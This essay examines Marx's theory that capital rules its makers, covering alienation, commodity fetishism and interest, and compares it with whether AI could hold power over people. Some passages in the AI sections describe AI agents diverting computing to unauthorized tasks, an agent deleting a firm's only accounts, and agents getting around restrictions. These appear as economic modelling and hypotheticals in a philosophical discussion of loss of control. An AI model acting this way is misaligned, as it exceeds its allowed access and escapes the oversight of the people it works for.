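# Capital as an alien power over its makers and the analogy to AI

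## Capital, power and the question whether a human product can rule its makers

Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and critic of economics, held that capital comes to rule the people whose work creates it. Later writers applied this idea to artificial intelligence (AI). Some treated capital and markets as an early form of AI, and others asked whether AI might come to rule people as Marx believed capital did. All of them need to explain how something people made could have power over people.

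A spinner in a cotton mill has no machine of her own and no land to live from, so she needs the job. Other workers built the mill's spinning machines years earlier, for wages, and the machines now belong to the mill's owners. The owners set her hours, and the speed of the machines sets her pace. The owners' firm also owns the yarn she makes and spends part of the income from it on more machines. Machinery built by past workers therefore shapes the terms of her work, and her work adds to the machinery that the next spinner will face. Marx wrote in *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864* that "Capital employs the worker, not the worker capital." Machines cannot literally hire anyone, so whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on what Marx meant by capital.

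### Marx's terms

Marx's main work, *Capital* (1867), begins with the commodity, a useful thing that passes to its user by exchange. A commodity has a use value, which is its capacity to satisfy some want, and an exchange value, which is the proportion in which it trades for other things, such as wheat for iron. When it trades for money, its exchange value is a price. The grain that a medieval peasant grew for the lord's rent and the parson's tithe fed other people, but Marx did not count it as a commodity because it was not exchanged.

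Marx thought there must be some common quantity behind these trading proportions. He identified it as labor, measured by the time production takes under normal conditions and with average skill. This is the labor theory of value. He gave the example of the power loom, which he estimated had cut the labor of weaving a given quantity of yarn in England by about half. Handloom weavers still needed as many hours as before, but what they produced in an hour fell to half its former value.

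The spinner sells a commodity that Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, called labor-power, meaning the mental and physical capabilities a person uses in producing anything useful. A wage worker sells this capacity for a limited period; someone who sold it once and for all would be a slave. Marx called such workers free in a double sense, because they can legally sell their own labor-power and are also "free" of anything else to sell or work with. On his account, the wage covers the goods that keep a worker able to work, by the standard customary in the country. Suppose a day's supply of those goods takes six hours of labor to produce and the working day lasts twelve. The employer keeps the value the worker adds in the other six hours, which Marx called surplus value and took to be the source of profit.

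Capital is wealth that someone advances in order to get back more wealth. The economists Marx criticized defined it more loosely, as any tools, materials and provisions that serve further production. He objected that this definition makes a Kirghiz who cuts rushes with a stolen knife to make a boat as much a capitalist as the banker Rothschild. Marx had already argued in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) that a machine for spinning cotton becomes capital only under certain conditions, chiefly the existence of a class of people who have nothing to sell but their ability to work. A spinner who owned the machine would get the same yarn out of it, but it would not be capital. In later manuscripts, Marx compared the machine to a chair with a velvet cover, which is a throne in some situations, but not because of anything in the chair itself.

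Marx's best-known example is a Mr. Peel, who shipped £50,000 worth of provisions and equipment from England to the Swan River colony in Western Australia, along with 300 working-class men, women and children. Because land was freely available there, the workers left him, and he soon had no servant to make his bed or fetch him water. Marx retold the story in the last chapter of *Capital Volume One* to show that capital is "not a thing, but a social relation between persons". Peel still had his equipment, but it gave him no power over workers who no longer needed it to make a living.

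Marx took the anecdote from Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who was promoting a colonization scheme, so it is weak historical evidence. The scheme itself is better evidence that colonies that already had tools and seed still needed a policy to turn them into capital. Wakefield wanted governments to price colonial land so high that immigrants would have to work for wages for years before they could buy any.

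Most economists reject the labor theory of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) dates the theory's abandonment to the 1870s and lists the main objections. No satisfactory measure reduces skilled and unskilled labor to a single unit. Land has a price although nobody produced it. One could build a formally identical theory with corn in place of labor. And if labor alone yields surplus value, industries that spend a larger share of their capital on wages should earn higher rates of profit, but they do not. Marx tried to solve this last problem, and whether he succeeded is still disputed. The theory still has some defenders, including the economist Duncan Foley (*Defending the Labor Theory of Value*, 2025).

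Much of what Marx said about power does not depend on the labor theory of value. Economists can describe the spinner's need for a job, the owners' title to the machines and the effect of a faster loom on hand weavers using ordinary prices. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that even the charge of exploitation survives without the theory, because workers need not create value as long as they create the products that have value and owners take part of that value. The claim that profit consists only of unpaid labor time does depend on the theory and fails without it.

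### What "capital rules people" could mean

The power of capital may be shorthand for the rule of owners. Thomas Hodgskin, an English radical, wrote in an 1825 pamphlet that capital is "a sort of cabalistic word", invented by those who fleece mankind "to conceal the hand that shears them". Marx copied the passage into his manuscripts, along with one from another radical, John Francis Bray, who observed that if every capitalist in the kingdom vanished in a moment, none of its wealth would vanish with them. For writers like these, the spinner is subject to particular people, whose orders are backed by property law, and talk of capital's power hides those people.

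But suppose the mill's owner decides to shorten the working day. Rival mills keep their hours, sell cheaper yarn and take the customers, and before long there may be no mill in which to be generous. Each rival is in the same position. Here "capital rules people" names constraints that nobody commands, and they bind owners as well as workers, though owners bear them in greater comfort. The handloom weavers are a case in point, since no one issued an order that their hour should be worth half as much. (Whether pressure of this sort deserves the name of power, when no agent exercises it, divides theorists.)

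Marx encouraged this understanding when he wrote in the preface to *Capital* that he dealt with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". Scholars disagree about how far he meant it. The French philosopher Étienne Balibar took him to hold that individuals in their economic roles are "nothing more than masks". Radical Philosophy's *The theatre of economic categories* replies that a person who wears a mask is distinct from it, and that Marx's own wording keeps the two apart. The reply fits the passages better, and if it is right, the mill owner could still act otherwise but would suffer for it.

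The boldest version treats capital as an agent with aims that it pursues through the people who serve it. Marx's language often suggests this. In his manuscripts he calls capital a monster endowed with life, and in the sentence about capital employing the worker he says that the things that employ the worker have a consciousness and will of their own. But he adds in the same sentence that they have these "in the shape of the capitalist", so the will belongs to a human being acting on behalf of a sum of money. Marx's text therefore gives less support to a literal reading than his imagery suggests.

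Some recent writers still take the analogy literally. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes capital in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a method for training AI systems by reward. It argues that capital is in some ways an AI, partly because markets process far more quantified value than any participant can. Markets may do this, but processing more value doesn't require a system to want anything.

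These claims concern different things and call for different remedies. Giving the mill to its spinners would end the owners' rule, but the spinners would still have to compete to sell yarn and might vote to keep the old hours. If capital had an objective of its own, a change of owners might not alter that either. The claims are also compatible, since owners may well command workers while competition determines many of the orders they give.

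### The same question about AI

"AI rules people" can have the same three meanings, and the third is worth discussing because of AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as an AI model that developers have set up to pursue goals, which users often state in plain language. It has tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and software that connects them so that it can plan and act over many steps with little supervision.

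Training shapes what the model does. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model as it works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs, such as answers that people prefer or that are verified as correct, and penalizes others. Developers choose the examples and the rewards, but they do not write the resulting behavior line by line, and it can differ from what they wanted.

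People may simply rule through such systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can change power relations among people without acting independently, because surveillance, prediction and persuasion extend the reach of whoever controls them. This requires no malfunction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found eight speakers who argued, much as Hodgskin did about capital, that the danger lies in human misuse because AI is a tool with no will of its own.

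It is also possible that nobody rules. A bank might hand its lending decisions to an AI system because its competitors have done so and the results look good, and some years later no one on the staff can check the decisions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this passive loss of control, a term it takes from an earlier edition of the safety report. Competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate until the decisions are too complex or opaque to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that several parties can lose control at the same time, so one party's loss need not be another's gain. The paper cites a finding that three companies accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure in their services could spread across many firms at once.

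Active loss of control occurs when AI systems themselves act in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models this in an economic setting close to the mill. Firms delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from the owners' work to an unauthorized task. Prices discourage this, because the more the agents divert, the scarcer useful computing becomes and the more an additional unit of it earns in production. This effect weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss common to all humans, since such a loss would cut the return to production more than the agent's reward from diversion. Pinter assumes that agents tend to divert computing, so the model is not evidence that they have such aims. It does show that market pressure can operate alongside an agent's aims and may restrain the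 agent.

All of this involves a distinction between an instrument of power, which people use to exercise power over others, and an independent holder of power, whose power no person can direct. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes a rough test under which A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. Software that applies rules its programmers wrote fails the last condition, and the people who installed it hold the power. A system that learned its own way of deciding, and that works too fast and too widely for its operators to control, may meet that condition.

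Lazar counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. That seems hasty, because a company that can retrain, restrict or withdraw a chatbot keeps a good deal of control over it. Whether the chatbot itself exercises power depends on how much control counts as "effective". Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) allows for this, since it holds that such systems, even where they exercise power themselves, are always also tools by which some people exercise power over others.

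Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and call certain advanced systems "de facto centers of power", a fourth actor in society beside people, states and enterprises. Their claim is about what the systems do and leaves aside whether they are conscious or count as persons. Their examples include screening job applicants and approving loans. Firms chose to hand over those decisions, and where they could still take them back, the systems are better described as instruments than as independent holders of power.

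Being beyond human control is also different from having aims. A market may have no aims even if nobody can control it, while an AI agent might have aims and remain firmly under control. In a 1926 passage that Lazar uses as an epigraph, the American philosopher John Dewey wrote that an instrument can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not".

How could machines, money and markets that people made come to have power over both the spinner and her employer? Is that power always just the power of some people over others? If not, could AI come to hold power in the same way capital did, or would it have to do so differently?

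## How the product of labor becomes an alien power

In 1844, when he was twenty-six and new to economics, Marx first tried to explain how people's own products could rule them. The notebooks in which he did this stayed unpublished until 1932 (Musto, *Alienation Redux*, 2021). The edition *Marx's Economic & Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* describes them as an unfinished work, partly a rough draft, with a considerable portion lost.

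### From an "economic fact" to bondage

In *Estranged Labour*, the last part of the first notebook, Marx accepted the economists' premises, including private property, wages and competition. He began with what he called an actual economic fact: "The worker becomes all the poorer the more wealth he produces". He refused to begin with an imagined original state of mankind because he thought that would assume what needs explaining, as theologians do when they explain evil by the fall of man.

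Marx then put this fact in more general terms. Whenever people make something, their work becomes part of an object, as a spinner's work becomes part of the yarn. He called this objectification. Under wage labor, the worker also loses the object, because the mill owns the yarn, along with the raw cotton and machines she would need to spin for herself. This loss becomes bondage because she can now get materials to work on and food to eat only through a job. Marx concluded that the more workers add to what other people own, the more their own product, capital, dominates them.

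On this account, objectification becomes alienation under particular economic conditions. (Marx used two German words for alienation, translated as "alienation" and "estrangement", but did not distinguish between them.) Musto stresses the contrast with the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who treated alienation as part of labor itself. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács later admitted that he had likewise confused objectification with alienation. If making things were alienating in itself, people could escape alienation only by ceasing to make them, whereas Marx thought that abolishing private property would be enough.

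### The model of religion

Marx took the pattern from the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach's theory of religion. In *Essence of Christianity* (1841), Feuerbach argued that God is human nature, freed from individual limits and worshiped as a separate being. People attribute their own love, wisdom and justice to God in perfect form, without noticing. They then see themselves as objects of this being's judgment and care. "In order to enrich God, man must become poor", Feuerbach wrote. For example, believers who hold that God alone is good come to regard themselves as wicked and incapable of good.

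Marx thought the same of the worker, who "puts his life into the object" and finds that it no longer belongs to him. The comparison shows how a thing could gain power over the people who put everything into it. But the two cases call for different remedies. Feuerbach's God depends on a mistake, so a believer who recognizes the mistake has no God left to obey, while a spinner may know exactly who built the machines and still need the job. Feuerbach also thought that believers get back what they give up, since the God they imagine acts for their salvation, whereas mill owners do not run mills for the spinners' benefit.

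The religious model also suggests that one side can gain only what the other loses, which may be true of virtues divided between God and man but isn't true of production. A mill that makes more yarn can raise both wages and profits in the same year, though whether British mills did so is a historical question.

### Did workers grow poorer as they produced more?

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared how fast output per worker and real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) grew in Britain. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the condition of English workers in an 1845 book. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Marx was therefore writing at about the time the pattern he had noticed ended.

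By Allen's figures, labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20 percent to more than 40. The average worker did not become poorer in absolute terms, even before 1840.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the fall in labor's share. He calculates that Allen's method should show output per worker growing by 39 percent, not 46. He also cites two rival estimates of wage growth over the same years, 35 and 46.5 percent, though he sees no good reason to prefer the data behind them. His main correction is to how Allen adjusted wages for prices. Allen used the prices of what workers bought, which is the right way to judge their standard of living, but calculating labor's share of income requires the prices of what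 the economy produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly becoming cheaper. On that basis labor's share changed little, and profits gained mainly at the expense of land rents. Some economists have treated Engels' pause as a warning about AI, and Crafts advises them to look elsewhere for a precedent.

So the economic fact is false if it means that workers' pay fell. If it means that workers received a shrinking share of what they produced, it may be true of the decades before Marx wrote, depending on whether Allen or Crafts is right, but it is not true of the decades after. These figures are averages, which can rise even while some workers, such as handloom weavers, go hungry.

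In Allen's explanation of the two periods, new technology increased the demand for capital and raised the rate of profit. Owners saved part of their profits and invested in more equipment, and once investment had caught up with the technology, wages rose along with productivity. Marx also believed that workers' output went into a growing mass of capital, but he expected that growth to impoverish them, while in Allen's model it eventually raised their pay.

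Marx did not think higher pay would end alienation. If workers forced wages up, he wrote, the result would be "nothing but better payment for the slave". He was partly right, since a spinner on double pay would still have no say over what the mill made or what happened to the product. But he had presented alienation as the meaning of the economic fact, so if that fact is false, he needs another basis for alienation. Higher pay can also give workers some power, since a spinner with savings can hold out for better terms or even leave, as Mr. Peel's workers did in Western Australia.

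### Four aspects of alienation

A better basis is Marx's description of work itself, most of which does not depend on the level of wages. He argued that the worker's alienation from her product only sums up her alienation from the work of making it. She does that work at someone else's direction and to meet needs that lie outside it, and she avoids it "like the plague" when nothing compels her. Marx wrote that she feels at home only when she is not working.

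From these two losses Marx derived another, alienation from species-being, meaning what distinguishes humans as a species, above all the capacity for free, conscious activity. Bees and beavers also build, but only what they or their young immediately need, while people can decide what to make, work even when they don't need to, and shape things "in accordance with the laws of beauty". Wage labor reduces this capacity to a means of staying alive.

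The last aspect is alienation from other people. Someone who is alienated from her own work also sees others according to their place in production. For example, a spinner sees the overseer as the person who supervises her, and he sees her as a source of labor.

Part of Marx's account reads like a description of how workers feel. Read that way, it is too sweeping, because some people enjoy their paid work. The rest is about who controls the work and its results, and workers who enjoy their jobs may still control neither.

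### To whom does the alien power belong?

Near the end of the text, Marx asked to whom the product of labor belongs if it confronts the worker as an alien power. He considered the gods, for whom people in Egypt, India and Mexico had once built temples, but replied that neither the gods alone nor nature had ever been the lords of labor. He concluded that "only man himself can be this alien power over man". The worker's product has power over him because its master is another man, who is independent of him and hostile to him.

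In this answer, the yarn and the machines are instruments, and the power belongs to their owner. That is surprisingly ordinary after pages describing a world of objects that rises up against its makers. Hodgskin could have agreed with it, since he saw only owners behind the power of capital.

In *Profit of Capital*, which comes before *Estranged Labour* in the same notebook, Marx called capital "the governing power over labour and its products". He wrote that the capitalist has this power because he owns capital, not because of any personal qualities. Marx then promised to show "the governing power of capital over the capitalist himself". He might have done so in *Estranged Labour*, but the manuscript breaks off just as he turns from the worker to the person who owns the product.

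Marx returned to the idea in the third notebook of the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts* but did not work it out. He wrote that "an inhuman power rules over everything", including the capitalists. A few lines later he described a kind of rich man who squanders his fortune on pleasure and still treats wealth as a mere means. He wrote that such a man has not yet experienced wealth as an alien power over himself, which implies that other owners have.

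The power can be both "only man" and "inhuman" if the phrases refer to different things. The spinner's immediate master is a human being, the mill owner, but he keeps his position only while the mill makes money, and he did not choose that condition. In *Estranged Labour* Marx reached the answer "only man" by elimination, but he considered only gods, nature and "some other man". He left out an arrangement among many people that none of them controls. Such an arrangement is human in that it consists only of people and what they do, yet no one in it is the master Marx was looking for. He came closer to describing it in *Capital*, with the theory of commodity fetishism, in which relations between producers appear as powers of the things they exchange.

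### Private property as result and cause

Marx began by taking private property for granted, as the economists did, but then claimed that it is the consequence of alienated labor, "just as the gods are originally not the cause but the effect" of human confusion. He added that the relationship becomes reciprocal only later. Yet property seems to come first, since the spinner has to work for someone else when others already own the machines and the land.

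The circularity is harmless because the cause and the result occur at different times. Past spinners' work paid for the machines that present spinners depend on, so property is a result of one round of work and a cause of the next. In *Antithesis of Capital and Labour*, in the second notebook, Marx writes, "The worker produces capital, capital produces him". Allen's model, in which owners finance investment out of profits, has much the same loop.

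This explains how the relationship continues once it exists, but not how it started. Somebody had to work for an owner before any profits from wage labor could be invested. Marx saw the problem and asked how people came to alienate their labor. He then wrote that putting the question this way "already contains its solution", but it does not, and the notebook ends soon afterwards.

In *Capital*, Marx instead gave a historical account of how the cycle began, in which force played a large part and landowners drove English peasants off the land. Allen rejects one part of this account, arguing that the enclosures authorized by Parliament did not drive workers from the land and that poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. His argument does not cover earlier evictions. Whatever their extent, the origin of the cycle is a question for historians, and analyzing the concept of alienated labor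 could not have answered it.

### Does the argument need a human essence?

In Marx's early writings, people are estranged from their species-being, an idea the French philosopher Louis Althusser considered the fatal weakness of those writings. In *Marxism and Humanism*, Althusser (1964) reconstructed them as a story in which human beings lose their essence to property, religion and the state and finally take it back. He argued that such a story "must presuppose a definite pre-existing essence", one that is universal and present in each individual. He held that Marx broke with this idea in 1845 and replaced it with concepts for analyzing particular societies, such as forces and relations of production. Althusser called the result theoretical anti-humanism, by which he meant that an essence of man explains nothing about how a society works, though he did not deny that exploitation should end.

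The evidence for a clean break is mixed. Musto notes that Marx rarely used the word "alienation" in the works he published. But Marx's manuscripts of the 1860s still describe things as employing workers, so he kept the idea of an alien power long after 1845, whether or not he also kept the concept of species-being.

One reply is to keep the idea of a human essence but treat it as historical. Sève (1974), in *Man in Marxist Theory*, argued that for the mature Marx the human essence is the ensemble of social relations and does not reside in the isolated individual. This avoids the assumption that Althusser attacked, but if the spinner's essence consists of the social relations she lives in, then wage labor is part of it, and it is hard to see how wage labor could estrange her from it.

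The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi gives up the idea of a human essence altogether. According to *Reconstructing alienation*, a review of her work, she accepts that the criticism of essentialism has become philosophical common sense. She still wants to keep the concept of alienation, because she thinks justice, the main concern of liberal philosophers, fails to capture troubles such as meaninglessness and indifference to the world. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Entfremdung* explains that Jaeggi defines alienation as "a relation of relationlessness". Alienated people do have a relation to themselves and their world, but it is defective because they have failed to make their lives their own. Her examples include an academic who has lost control over the course of his life and a young professional who cannot identify with his social roles. Their problem lies in how they take up their desires,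 roles and circumstances, not in the loss of an original self they could recover, so Jaeggi does not need to say what a human being essentially is.

This answers Althusser's objection, but it shifts attention away from factory labor. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Jaeggi pays little attention to the social criticism Marx made famous, which locates alienation in social practices, such as labor under capitalism, whatever the participants think or feel. Her account fits an academic who drifts through his career better than a spinner who has no other way to earn a living. The mill could still dismiss a spinner who identified fully with her trade and took pride in the yarn.

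## Commodity fetishism: how relations between people appear as powers of things

In 1844 Marx traced the product's power over the worker to the person who owned it. In the first chapter of *Capital*, he considered producers who work for themselves and sell what they make, and argued that even they come under the power of their products. He called this the fetishism of commodities, after the religious practice of treating a man-made object as if it had powers of its own.

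### How prices come to rule producers

In *The Fetishism of Commodities and the Secret Thereof*, Marx argued that commodities are puzzling because they are produced for sale. Their usefulness is not puzzling, since a table made out of wood is still a wooden thing. Neither is labor as such, since all work uses up brain, nerve and muscle, and every society has to care how long it takes to feed itself. When people produce independently for sale, nobody assigns them tasks, and they have no contact with one another until they exchange their goods. They find out how far their work counts as part of what society needs only through that exchange, as a ratio between one product and another.

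Suppose a weaver makes 20 yards of linen a week and sells it at a shilling a yard. Yarn costs her 8 shillings, which leaves her 12 to live on. A bootmaker in another town sells his boots at 10 shillings a pair, so a pair of boots trades for 10 yards of linen. One winter some farming families short of money take up weaving, and the extra linen brings the price down to half a shilling a yard. The weaver's 20 yards now bring in 10 shillings, which leaves her 2 after she pays for yarn. Even weaving twice as much would leave her only 4, so she sells her loom and looks for a job in a mill.

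The bootmaker has changed nothing about his work, yet a pair of his boots now buys 20 yards of linen. He gave the weaver no orders and has never heard of her, and the farming families did not set out to ruin her. People's actions caused everything that happened to her, but she experienced them as a change in what her linen could buy. In Marx's account, what producers do together looks to them like the movement of objects "which rule the producers instead of being ruled by them".

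Marx thought that the labor time each product requires governs such movements, and he compared its effect to that of gravity when a house falls on someone. Economists who reject his theory of value can still accept the weaver's story, because it assumes only that more sellers lower the price. They would add that the lower price is useful because it discourages people from weaving linen that nobody wants. Marx agreed that prices keep adjusting the different kinds of work to the proportions society needs, but he objected that the producers neither foresee nor control the adjustment.

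Marx described people who manage without production for exchange to show that commodity fetishism is peculiar to it. Robinson Crusoe keeps a ledger of how long each task takes him. A peasant family divides up the spinning and plowing by age, sex and season. A medieval serf knows exactly how much of his labor goes to his lord, so the lord's power over him is plain to see. Finally, Marx imagined a community of free people who work to a common plan, and expected their relations to be "perfectly simple and intelligible". That seems optimistic for anything larger than a village, because a national plan, like a market, would have to move some weavers out of weaving for reasons few of them could follow, though they would know who had made the decision.

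### The false part and the true part

The weaver might think that being worth a shilling a yard is a property of linen, like its width. Marx noticed that once the ratios at which goods trade become stable, people take them for facts of nature. A ton of iron and two ounces of gold then seem equal in value just as a pound of each is equal in weight. This part of the appearance is false, because value is not a physical property of goods. The economist Samuel Bailey had written that a pearl is valuable as a pearl, and Marx replied that no chemist had yet found exchange value in one.

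But the price of linen really did ruin the weaver. Marx wrote that the relations between producers' labors appear to them "as what they really are, material relations between persons and social relations between things". The wording seems deliberate, even though he had just called the appearance fantastic, because another translation, *The Fetishism of the Commodity and Its Secret*, has almost the same wording. It also fits the example, since the weaver and the bootmaker have no dealings as people, and the only connection between her work and his is the price their goods will fetch.

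In *Essence and Appearance*, the British political theorist Norman Geras separated these two sides of fetishism, calling them mystification and domination. A weaver who reads Marx may escape the mystification but not the domination, since her linen still sells for half a shilling. Marx made the same point about his own discovery, comparing it to the discovery of the gases that make up the air, which left the atmosphere unchanged.

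Marx's comparison with religion therefore fits only half of the theory. The price of linen still constrains people who know where it comes from, whereas Feuerbach's God loses its power once people recognize that they created it.

Geras also warned against the opposite error of treating value as imaginary. He quoted the sociologists Berger and Pullberg, who defined alienation as a process in which man forgets that he has produced the world he lives in. Geras answered that if forgetting were the whole problem, a reminder should be enough to solve it. Money, for example, has value only because people accept it, but a tenant who realizes this still has to pay rent.

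Geras thought the two sides belong together because people cannot control social relations they misunderstand. That is plausible, but understanding alone would not give them control. Even if all the weavers understood why linen had become cheap, they would still need a way to act together, such as agreeing to weave less, and each of them could gain by breaking the agreement.

### Money that seems to breed money

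Marx believed the appearance becomes more misleading with capital. In *The General Formula for Capital*, a later chapter of the same book, a merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx wrote this as M–C–M′, for money, commodity and more money. A moneylender seems to skip the cotton, which leaves only M–M′.

Marx returned to the moneylender in *Externalization of the Relations of Capital in the Form of Interest-Bearing Capital*, a chapter of the third volume of *Capital*. Someone who lends £1,000 at 5 percent has £1,050 a year later. The lender sees only time passing in between, so money seems to yield interest as naturally as a pear tree bears pears. Marx called money in this role an "automatic fetish".

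Here too, the appearance is partly true. The lender does get the £50, and a court will enforce the debt. But £1,000 in a locked chest stays £1,000, so somebody has to earn the interest. In one of Marx's examples, the borrower is an industrialist who makes a 15 percent profit. On a loan of £1,000 he makes £150, then pays the lender £50, lives on £50 and puts £50 back into the business. If his profit fell to 3 percent, he would make only £30 but still owe the £50.

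The eighteenth-century writer Richard Price overlooked this. He calculated that a penny lent at 5 percent compound interest at the birth of Christ would have grown by his own day into more than 150 million earths of solid gold. Prime Minister William Pitt based a scheme for paying off the national debt on this idea. Marx replied that the surplus from which borrowers pay interest is limited by the number of workers and the hours in their day.

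Beverley Best took Marx's phrase as the title of her 2024 book on the third volume of *Capital*, *The Automatic Fetish*. In an interview about the book, O'Brien and Best's *The Perceptual Physics of Capital*, she uses "perceptual physics" to mean the regular way capitalism produces appearances that hide the source of profit. She sees this as part of how the system works rather than a mistake individuals make.

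The concealment starts with how a business counts its costs. Suppose a mill owner spends £800 on cotton and machinery and £200 on wages, and sells the yarn for £1,100. His books show a profit of £100 on an outlay of £1,000, or 10 percent, as if every pound had contributed equally. In Marx's theory, only the workers added new value, so the £100 surplus is 50 percent of the £200 spent on their wages. The owner has no reason to calculate it that way, because it wouldn't help him run the mill.

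Competition further hides the source of profit. Owners move their money to wherever it earns most, which tends to even out profit rates, so a firm with many machines and few workers earns about as much on its outlay as one with the opposite mix. The profit then divides into interest for lenders, rent for landowners and a remainder for the business. Each payment seems to have its own source, with rent coming from land and profit from capital. Marx, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, called this the most fetishistic expression of capitalist production.

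Geras treats the wage differently, as an outright illusion, because it seems to pay for all of a spinner's hours, including those Marx counted as unpaid.

Friedrich Engels put the third volume together from manuscripts Marx left unfinished, and scholars disagree about whether it forms a single argument, as Best believes. The larger problem is that her account of hidden profit needs the labor theory of value, which most economists reject. They can explain interest as payment for waiting and for risk. Marx's answer to Richard Price depends much less on the theory, since interest is still a claim on what other people produce, whatever justifies it.

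Such a claim can still be very powerful. In an interview with Gaillard-Garrido, Best compares production to a dog, trade to its tail and finance to a flea on the tail, and asks why the flea so often appears to be in charge. One reason is that a mill owner in debt has to pay his 5 percent interest out of the mill's income before he can use that income for anything else.

*Inhuman Intelligence*, the political theorist Jordan Ecker's review of Best's book in the Cleveland Review of Books, goes much further. Ecker takes her argument to mean that a "misaligned artificial intelligence" already runs the world, misaligned in the sense that it works toward ends that are not human. Best herself calls value a "social thermostat" that regulates production, and says it has no consciousness or will. The thermostat fits the weaver's case better, because linen could become cheap without anyone or anything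 intending it.

### Is belief in autonomous AI a fetish?

While Ecker uses Marx to argue that capital resembles AI, Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026) uses him to argue that the autonomy people see in AI is itself a fetish. The essay is about the singularity, a predicted moment when intelligence greater than ours transforms the world. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in a 1993 paper that described four ways it might happen. Computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence, large networks might do so together with their users, people might merge closely with computers, or biologists might improve the human mind. The essay asks why the popular version kept only the first, in which computers wake up by themselves.

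Compact draws on Lukács, who built on Marx's theory of fetishism in the 1920s. Lukács wrote that under capitalism a person's own labor becomes "something that controls him by virtue of an autonomy alien to man". Of Vinge's scenarios, the first matches that description most closely, and Compact thinks this is why it won. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are products of human work, including that of everyone who wrote their training text. On Compact's account, people mistake them for agents following their own course, which everyone else must accept. The essay builds on Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's view that these models are social technologies, more like libraries or markets than agents in the making.

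This may explain why the idea appeals to people, but an idea can be popular because of capitalism and still be correct. Compact relies on Farrell and Shalizi to show that the models are not agents, and the theory of fetishism adds nothing to their case.

An AI agent also differs from linen in that its behavior is a causal property of the system. People who describe that behavior are not projecting a social relation onto a thing. Linen does nothing to bring about its own price, which would disappear if people stopped exchanging things. Similarly, no chemist could find the price of a pearl by examining the pearl. But suppose a firm sets an AI agent to tidy up its files, and the agent deletes the only copy of the accounts. The deletion results from the model's internal connections, its instructions and its access to the firm's computer, and would have happened whatever the staff believed about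 AI. Engineers could run the same system on another machine and look for the same tendency there.

This reply does not show that AI models have goals, which would need separate evidence. A landmine also goes off without anyone's command, and it has no aims. But people do not necessarily control what they make. For example, a laboratory can breed a virus that then spreads however its biology allows.

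The charge of fetishism is much stronger against claims about AI's place in society. An AI-generated credit score affects a loan applicant only when a bank decides to act on it. "AI is replacing the clerks" usually means that an employer is replacing them with AI. Saying that models create wealth by themselves resembles the moneylender's view of his £1,000, because it leaves out the writers, engineers and power-plant workers whose work the revenue depends on.

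The claim that AI will advance whatever anyone does is also open to the charge of fetishism, though it is partly true. Companies and governments decide how much to spend on AI, and together they could decide differently. But a company that held back alone might lose its customers to a rival, so to its managers the pace of development seems to come from outside. Telling them that AI is a human product would help them little, just as explaining the price of linen would do little for the weaver. Compact sees hope in the public's wariness of AI but concedes that turning this into political action is "a big if".

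People can, however, test predictions about how a particular system will behave, such as whether an agent will get around its restrictions or whether training has given it aims that its developers did not want. Calling these predictions fetishism does not refute them. Dismissing them on that ground would repeat the error Geras warned against, of treating a power as imaginary because people helped make it.

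The two kinds of power can also occur together. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent trade shares with the firm's money. How the system works determines which orders the agent places, but the orders have an effect only because banks, exchanges and courts honor them. If the firm closes the account, the agent loses its power in the market but keeps its tendencies. If the firm retrains the model instead, the tendencies may change, but the money will buy as much as before.

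## How capital comes to pursue a single objective

The people who manage capital keep trying to turn it into more money, which gives it a more definite direction than a price has. The price of linen can ruin a weaver, but it rises as easily as it falls. In *The General Formula for Capital*, Marx tried to explain this pursuit of more money by comparing two ways of using money.

### Selling to buy and buying to sell

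A farmer sells some corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The farmer has spent the £3 for good, and the exchange was worth making even if the corn and the clothes had the same value, because he wanted clothes. Selling more corn next month would be a new transaction, which he has a reason to make only if he wants something else.

The cotton merchant starts and ends with money, and one sum of money differs from another only in size. Getting his £100 back would be pointless, since he could have kept it and avoided the risk. The trade makes sense only if it brings in more, so the circuit M–C–M′ has to end in M′ = M + ΔM, where ΔM is the merchant's gain of £10.

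The farmer has a reason to stop once he has enough clothes. The merchant's £110 is money just as the £100 was, so whatever reason he had to enlarge the first sum also applies to the second. If he spends the £110 on himself or locks it away, it stops being capital. To keep it as capital, he has to buy cotton again, so each round leads to another.

Suppose he makes a 10 percent profit in each of ten rounds. If he spends the £10 every time, he finishes with the £100 he began with, having spent £100 in profits on living. If he puts every profit back into cotton, he finishes with £100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about £259, and his next round will earn him almost £26 instead of £10.

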